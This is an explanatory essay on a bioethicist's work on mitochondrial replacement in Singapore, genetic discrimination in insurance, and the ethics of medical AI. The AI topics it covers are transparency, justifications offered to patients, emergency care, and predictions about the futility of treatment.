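Singapore's caution about mitochondrial replacement was mostly about safety. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *International calls to model problematic UK mitochondrial replacement legislation*, the country's Bioethics Advisory Committee advised against the technique in 2005 for lack of evidence that it was safe and feasible, and later reopened the question. In 2021 it again recommended waiting for better data. Schaefer and Labude accept that safety should guide regulation, so their argument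 doesn't show that waiting was wrong.

In 2025 scientists in Newcastle reported that eight babies had been born after the procedure. In *With UK success, should Singapore reconsider 3-parent IVF?*, a commentary for the broadcaster Channel NewsAsia, Schaefer (2025) asks whether this should change Singapore's position. He mentions that some people find the technique unnatural, an objection he and Savulescu had already considered in defending cultured meat. Others have religious objections to disrupting a child's lineage or destroying embryos. There are also medical risks, since some faulty mitochondria may remain and new mutations could affect later generations. He says the Newcastle results only partly answer these worries because they come from one small study.

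On the other side, he lists the prevention of painful, life-shortening disease and more choice for women who want a genetically related child. He doesn't mention a right to the procedure. In 2017 he and Labude had presented that right mainly as a limit on government interference, though they also wanted robust regulation. The commentary gives more space than the 2017 article to the resources required. Schaefer points out that a responsible programme would need public consultation, experts, preliminary research and possibly new laws, all for what is probably a small number of families. He ends by asking Singapore to restart the conversation, a much milder request than the 2017 article might suggest.

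He has also written about germline editing, a more drastic intervention that alters genes in ways future generations can inherit. In the title of a 2020 article listed on the NUS Centre for Biomedical Ethics' *SHAPES* page, he and four colleagues call for an international mechanism for reporting unethical germline editing experiments.

### Genetic discrimination

Insurers and employers may want to know what a person's genetic test shows. Schaefer wrote about this problem with Takahashi, Menon, Savulescu and four others in *npj Genomic Medicine*. NUS (2026) describes the article as a cross-sectional survey, which questions people at a single point in time. It covers the Singaporean public's experiences of genetic discrimination, knowledge of existing protections and willingness to take tests.

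In *From Pragmatism to Justice*, Takahashi, Chan and colleagues report that 20% of people in Singapore had experienced genetic discrimination, compared with 3% in Japan. They cautiously use this comparison to support stronger rules on life insurance. Schaefer presented the main figure in a talk he prepared with Takahashi and others.

Governments have two reasons for such rules. One is pragmatic, since people who fear for their insurance will avoid useful tests. The other is fairness, since nobody chooses their genes. The two reasons lead to different rules on family history. Insurers can go on asking whether an applicant's mother had cancer if the aim is to encourage testing, because the applicant doesn't need a test to find that out. But if the aim is fairness, insurers shouldn't use the answer, because people don't choose their mothers' illnesses either.

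Takahashi and colleagues compare six countries and find that the reasons for restricting insurers' use of genetic information are mostly pragmatic. They think justice is a better basis, because there isn't much evidence that bans increase testing, though they accept that fairness has to be weighed against the effects on insurance markets. Japan restricts the use of both test results and family history, and its insurance market hasn't collapsed, so they advise other countries to "be more like Japan". But people don't choose their age any more than their genes, and few would call it unjust for a life insurer to charge a 70-year-old more than a 30-year-old, so the argument needs a further reason why genes are different.

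The comparison with Japan is weaker evidence than it looks. Muto, Nagai and colleagues (2023), in *Is legislation to prevent genetic discrimination necessary in Japan?*, surveyed Japanese adults in 2017 and 2022 and found a rate of about 3% both times. The first survey came before the insurers' 2022 rules and the 2023 law that Takahashi and colleagues credit Japan with, so those measures can't explain the low rate. Muto and colleagues also say that Japanese society had mostly ignored the problem for decades. Differences in how many people take genetic tests, or in what they count as discrimination, could account for part of the gap, and a survey at one point in time can't show what caused it.

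Since 2021, an agreement between Singapore's health ministry and life insurers has restricted insurers' use of predictive genetic tests. Above a financial threshold, there are exceptions for tests involving Huntington's disease, inherited high cholesterol and the BRCA genes linked to breast cancer. In *Genetic testing is good for health. But what about insurance?* (The Straits Times, 2026), Menon, Savulescu and Saumya Jamuar discuss the BRCA genes by imagining Lina, a 30-year-old teacher whose mother had breast cancer in her 40s. Lina's basic state cover is safe, but she doesn't know how a test would affect her chances of buying private insurance, or whether an insurer could infer her risk from her mother's illness anyway.

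Australia has gone further than Singapore in restricting insurers' use of genetic tests. According to *Protecting against genetic discrimination requires more than a law* (2026), a nationwide ban on life insurers collecting genetic test results was due to begin on 8 October 2026. But Takahashi and colleagues report in their comparison that Australian insurers may still use family history, so someone in Lina's position could keep her test result private and still pay more for life insurance because of her mother's cancer.

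## What does he think doctors and patients need from medical AI?

Schaefer's papers on AI are about what happens when a model recommends a treatment and a doctor and patient have to decide whether to follow it. He and his co-authors think that patients need reasons they can check against their own values, and that doctors also benefit from knowing how the model reached its answer.

### Reasons for the patient

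Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, imagine Alice, who has advanced cancer and only months to live. She wants to be there for the birth of her granddaughter, who is due in six months. Her doctor, Bob, would choose chemotherapy, but an algorithm recommends palliative care, which aims at comfort. The algorithm maximises quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which give a year in poor health less weight than a year in good health. It does better on average than doctors on their own, but it is a black box, so nobody can fully follow how it gets from Alice's details to its recommendation. Bob recommends palliative care even though he can't tell her why the algorithm's recommendation differs from his own choice.

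Muralidharan and his co-authors object that this goes against shared decision-making, the norm that doctor and patient choose a treatment together in light of the patient's values. The treatment has to fit those values, and the patient has to be able to see why it does. They think it is paternalistic for a doctor who has known a patient for thirty years to say "trust me", even if the doctor is right and the patient has good reason to believe it, because the doctor has decided on the patient's behalf.

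Knowing that the algorithm maximises QALYs doesn't help Alice much. It may predict that chemotherapy would cause her more pain than she could stand, or that she would die before the birth even with treatment. Either would give her a reason to change her mind. But the algorithm may also leave the birth out of its calculations.

As a fix, Muralidharan and colleagues would have the AI offer reasons that the patient can accept or reject. They prefer this to asking patients about their values beforehand and feeding the answers into the model. A questionnaire that covered everything would be far too long, and the answers can change, for example when a patient's daughter discovers that she is pregnant.

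They call this justifiable AI. It is hypothetical, though they think large language models make it more feasible. A black-box model makes the recommendation, and a second model writes one or more arguments for why it would be right for the patient. In Alice's case, the argument might be that chemotherapy would add only six months of life and moderately reduce its quality. Bob checks this against the medical facts. Alice replies that six months is all she wants and she can put up with the discomfort, so she and Bob choose chemotherapy against the AI's advice. They now know which assumption behind that advice was wrong for her.

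The second model's argument needn't describe how the first model reached its recommendation. To show why, Muralidharan and his co-authors imagine Hal, a cancer patient whose AI also recommends palliative care. An explainer, a program that works out which factors influenced the black box in his case, lists his liking for badminton as one of the main ones. In the training data, for some reason, playing badminton correlated with the judgment that palliative care was best. Hal can't tell whether badminton is a proxy for something important or a quirk of the data. He may dismiss the recommendation and choose chemotherapy, even though palliative care is better for him. A justifiable AI would instead mention that chemotherapy can cause nausea, mouth sores and loss of appetite, and that few people would accept these for six more months of life. This reason is meaningful to Hal because he loves food.

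The case is persuasive partly because it stipulates that palliative care is right for Hal. Real patients don't know which treatment is right for them, and a strange explanation can be a sign that the model is wrong. In March 2022 Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu, in *Three Observations about Justifying AI*, discussed a model that rated people with asthma as less likely to die of pneumonia, and therefore recommended milder treatment for them. Those patients had done better only because doctors had treated them more aggressively. The three philosophers hoped that in such a case the second model would write an obviously bad justification, which would alert the doctor. But it might write a plausible one, whereas an accurate account of the first model would show that it treated asthma as lowering the risk of death.

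### Reasons for the doctor

Schaefer has also defended transparency, with Savulescu and James Edgar Lim, another colleague at the NUS centre. In *Critical Engagement* (Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu 2026; online December 2025), they set aside the usual arguments about what hospitals owe patients and ask what doctors stand to gain from transparency. They call a model transparent if practitioners, with the resources and training they are likely to have, can learn what matters about how it reaches its recommendations. Some models are simple enough for people to read directly. Others need a second model to describe them, and Lim and his co-authors count these as transparent only if the description is accurate.

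Suppose a doctor thinks a patient should have treatment X, but a transparent model recommends treatment Y. She sees that the patient's ethnicity contributed to the recommendation, looks into why, and learns that people of that ethnicity are more likely to have a genetic disposition to a disease. She had overlooked this, so she changes her mind. In another case, she might find that the model had mistakenly linked ethnicity to a condition, and stay with X even though the model is usually right. Lim and his co-authors call this critical engagement. The doctor weighs the reasons behind the model's recommendation before keeping or changing her judgment, much as she would with a colleague's.

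Now suppose the model is a black box. The doctor knows it is more accurate than doctors, but not why it recommends Y. If she stays with X, she knowingly does what is probably worse for the patient. If she switches to Y, she acts against her own judgment without knowing where her reasoning went wrong. Lim and colleagues think this threatens her integrity. They cite the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought requiring people to act against their convictions alienates them from their actions. She could also make up a reason for Y, but then she might deceive herself and the patient.

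The appeal to integrity seems fairly weak. Doctors already rely on specialists and laboratory tests they don't fully understand, and a patient would probably rather get the better treatment than have a doctor who stays true to her convictions. The stronger argument is that an explanation can help later patients. A doctor who simply deferred to the model would also have given this patient Y, as Lim and his co-authors admit, but she would have learned nothing about the disease she overlooked. Similarly, a nurse may sense that a patient who is struggling to breathe is going into cardiac arrest, without being able to say why. If a model points to the breathing pattern, the nurse can look out for it next time.

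Researchers can learn from transparent models too. Lim and his co-authors cite an AI model that linked blood levels of creatinine, a waste product, to how well some cardiac arrest patients did on a machine that takes over from the heart and lungs. Researchers then developed a new score, which included creatinine, to help decide who should get that treatment.

Schaefer had already raised the point about learning in the 2022 post, warning that doctors who rely on black boxes may stop improving. The point also fits his preference for indirect moral enhancement, since in both cases he wants people to get better at reasoning instead of just receiving the right answer.

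The evidence that explanations help is mixed. Some studies found that explanations made people less likely to over-rely on automated systems, though the effect depended on the kind of explanation and the field. Another found that they didn't improve results when clinicians didn't really understand them. Lim and his co-authors therefore want explanations in plain language and basic training in AI for doctors. They treat transparency as one reason among several for choosing a model, not a requirement, so a hospital might still prefer a more accurate black box.

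### Is a good justification enough?

In the same article, Schaefer criticises the justifiable AI that he helped propose in the 2024 paper. He worries that a language model can write a convincing case for almost anything. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu compare it to a brilliant rhetorician whom a doctor hires to defend all of her decisions, including the bad ones. Patients would have little reason to take the rhetorician's arguments seriously, and might even trust the doctor less. Some of their evidence that language models reason badly is about GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken. But better models don't remove the worry, because flaws in their more persuasive arguments would be harder to spot.

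They then suppose that someone builds a second model that reasons well and points out the first model's mistakes. Such a model would be very useful, but its arguments wouldn't have the first model's record of accurate predictions. An argument can be logical and fit a patient's values without predicting well what will happen to the next patient. If the second model could also do that, the hospital might as well use it alone.

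The 2024 and 2025 papers conflict less than this suggests. The 2024 paper says transparency is neither necessary nor always sufficient for justifying a treatment to a patient, and leaves open whether justifications should replace transparency or add to it. The 2025 paper is mainly about doctors, and accepts that justifications can sometimes support critical engagement. A hospital could explain to the doctor how the model works and give the patient reasons for the treatment.

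The 2024 and 2025 papers do conflict over Hal. In 2024 Schaefer and his co-authors thought the badminton explanation was irrelevant, and argued that it isn't paternalistic to withhold irrelevant information that might put a patient off a good treatment. In 2025 he, Lim and Savulescu suggested that badminton might be a sign of an active life, and that Hal's doctor could use it to start a conversation about what Hal values. This is a sensible use of an odd result, but the doctor would be guessing what badminton stands for, which comes close to the made-up reasons they warn against in the black-box case.

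Muralidharan and Savulescu went further in a March 2026 article that Schaefer did not co-write, though they thank him for comments. They argue that justifications serve the usual goals of transparency at least as well: fairness, trust, and the ability to challenge a decision or plan around it. They respond to the problem of the rhetorician by arguing that any case for a wrong recommendation must contain a mistake of fact or reasoning, and that people are better at finding other people's mistakes than at producing sound arguments themselves. This is true, but a busy doctor may still miss the mistake.

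In one of their examples, a doctor favours chemotherapy for Dave, while the AI recommends palliative care, partly because of his ethnicity. Dave's ethnicity is associated with a culture in which eating matters a great deal, and chemotherapy would spoil his enjoyment of food. Muralidharan and Savulescu say learning that ethnicity played a role wouldn't tell Dave or his doctor why palliative care is right for him. In *Critical Engagement*, the doctor also learns that ethnicity affected the recommendation, and this leads her to the fact she had missed. Both outcomes seem possible, depending on whether the doctor can work out what ethnicity is a proxy for.

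Their bank example is harder for them. A bank's AI rejects Sam, a black man with a credit score of 680, and gives the reasonable-sounding justification that his score is below 720. It typically rejects similar white applicants only if they score below 660. Muralidharan and Savulescu reply that auditors can catch this by comparing the justifications in many cases. That seems right, but Sam's justification doesn't help him see the problem. The goals they consider also don't include discovering medical facts that nobody knew, as in the creatinine case. A model that writes arguments from established knowledge seems less likely to help with that.

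### Emergency care

Critical engagement takes time, which is scarce in an emergency. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu cite a study of children in cardiac arrest in which each extra minute before the ambulance crew arrived lowered the odds of surviving to leave hospital by 12%. They accept that stopping to think about a model's reasons may do more harm than good.

Schaefer is the last author of *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare* (Lim, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2026), a literature review. The researchers searched the databases IEEE, PubMed and Scopus. The first search returned more than 5,000 results, so they added terms for emergency medical services, which cut the number to 199. Removing duplicates left 156. Lim and Schaefer picked 40 of these to read in full, and the final review covers 33.

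Transparency and the balance of benefits and harms each come up in 29 of the 33 papers. Bias comes up in 24, trust in 19, justice in 18 and privacy in 17. Only ten discuss empathy, and only eight discuss the role of human intuition. The reviewers judged 19 papers mostly positive about AI and none negative overall.

The reviewers were disappointed by how little the papers discuss emergencies specifically. An unconscious patient can't consent, and a paramedic has had no time to earn the patient's trust. Urgency might justify looser standards in some cases, but the high stakes might call for stricter ones. An emergency doctor may want only information that affects what to do next. Few papers address how much accuracy a hospital should give up for transparency. The reviewers suggest surveys that make people choose between such goods, combined with the collective version of reflective equilibrium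 that Savulescu and Schaefer are using in Singapore.

Only seven of the papers surveyed or interviewed people, mostly medical staff in Western countries. The reviewers recommend asking patients, families and people in East and Southeast Asia. The reviewers left out papers in other languages, which may explain part of the gap. They also included papers on intensive care, so it isn't very surprising that many of them barely cover ambulances. The counts show which topics come up, but not how good the arguments are.

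### When further treatment seems futile

Doctors sometimes call further treatment futile because they judge that it won't work or isn't worth pursuing. In intensive care, patients usually die if treatment stops. Some people define futility as a very low chance of benefit, but any cut-off, such as 1% or 0.1%, is arbitrary. A patient who will otherwise die may also reasonably want to take the chance. Others define futility by quality of life, so they might call an operation on a blocked bowel futile if the patient is permanently unconscious, even if the surgery would succeed.

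*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), which Schaefer co-wrote with five others, examines what AI could contribute under four different approaches to decisions about futility. It doesn't try to settle what futility means.

A hospital that follows the patient's preferences could use AI to list what the family and doctors disagree about and to flag factual errors. If the patient can't communicate and left no instructions, AI might predict what they would want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) traces the formal proposal for such a predictor to Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014. Their model would use survey data to estimate a patient's wishes from characteristics such as age, education and religion. Critics object that this shows what similar people want, which may not be what this patient wants.

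In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues therefore propose a version based on the individual patient. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, a 2026 critique, describes it as a language model fine-tuned on the patient's digital footprint, including social media. People's online posts may be a poor guide to what they would want on a ventilator. Preferences also change, and Prince and colleagues cite a review in which only about 70% of patients' wishes for end-of-life care stayed stable.

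They still think AI might do better than relatives, but they are inconsistent about how accurate relatives are. They first write that relatives and other surrogates misjudge a patient's preferences in a third to a half of cases. Later they write, without citing a source, that surrogates do no better than chance. When the question is whether to accept a treatment, chance would mean being wrong in half of cases, which is only the worst end of the range they first gave.

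Their main source for the first figure is a 2006 review. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, it covered 16 studies and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, all answering questions about hypothetical situations. Another source they cite addresses a different question, whether relatives can predict consent to research in intensive care. A predictor may therefore have to be right about two thirds of the time just to match relatives, and nobody has yet shown that the personalised version can do this.

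If a hospital bases its decisions on prognosis, AI could give doctors better estimates of survival. Researchers have already built models that predict whether patients on ventilators will be alive after 30 days, 90 days or a year. But a model can't determine what chance of survival is worth pursuing.

A hospital that has to ration treatment could use AI to compare costs with likely benefits. Prince and her co-authors know of no model that predicts both. One method they suggest is to rank patients separately by cost and by chance of success, then multiply the two ranks. Ranking ignores the size of the differences, so a patient who costs slightly more than another can rank the same as one who costs ten times as much. They also point out that doctors sometimes tell families that treatment is futile when the real reason is expense. An explainable model could make the reason clearer.

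The remaining approach is to look for a fair process. AI could guide the two sides through a dispute before it reaches a committee or court, or compare a family's request with the results of a local survey. A request that the survey shows to be unusual could still be reasonable.

Under all four approaches, Prince and her co-authors want doctors or courts to make the final decision. Someone has to take responsibility for a decision about life and death and consider everything relevant to it, including what the model leaves out. Accuracy alone isn't enough. If patients would rather have a relative decide for them, even a less accurate one, respecting their autonomy may rule out leaving the decision to AI. An AI prediction could also complicate a dispute between the family and the doctor by adding a third opinion.

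Doctors are often one side of the dispute, so leaving decisions to them isn't neutral. Prince and her co-authors mention a similar criticism of hospital committees, that they may just hand the decision to more doctors.

They are fairly accepting of black-box models. Families often distrust futility decisions because doctors haven't been open about their reasons, which favours explainable models. But doctors can't always explain their own judgments, and a more accurate black box may be worth having, especially if a doctor or another AI can give reasons afterwards. This view is closer to that of the 2024 paper than to that of *Critical Engagement*.

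### Predictions that make themselves true

A model that learns from past decisions may treat their effects as facts about the disease. In the asthma case, aggressive treatment made a vulnerable group look safe. Judgments of futility carry the opposite risk. If doctors stop treating patients who could have lived, those patients die, and their deaths seem to confirm that treatment was futile.

For example, suppose that 20 out of 100 similar patients would survive if doctors treated them all. Doctors withdraw treatment from 50, chosen without regard to who would have survived, and all 50 die. About 10 of the other 50 survive. A model trained on all 100 would estimate the chance of survival at 10%, half the true figure with treatment. If the hospital considers treatment futile when the chance of survival is below 15%, it will stop treating patients like these, and the next 100 will all die.

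Prince and her co-authors propose giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions affected. Excluding the 50 patients whose treatment stopped would leave 10 survivors out of 50, which gives the correct survival rate, 20%. But using data from 50 patients instead of 100 makes the random error in the estimate about 40% larger.

The remedy also works less well if doctors mainly stop treating the sickest patients, as they probably do. The 50 who stay in treatment might then include 15 of the 20 who could survive, and the model would estimate the chance of survival at 30%, which is too high. Prince and her co-authors suggest also looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. That should help, but there may not be many such patients.
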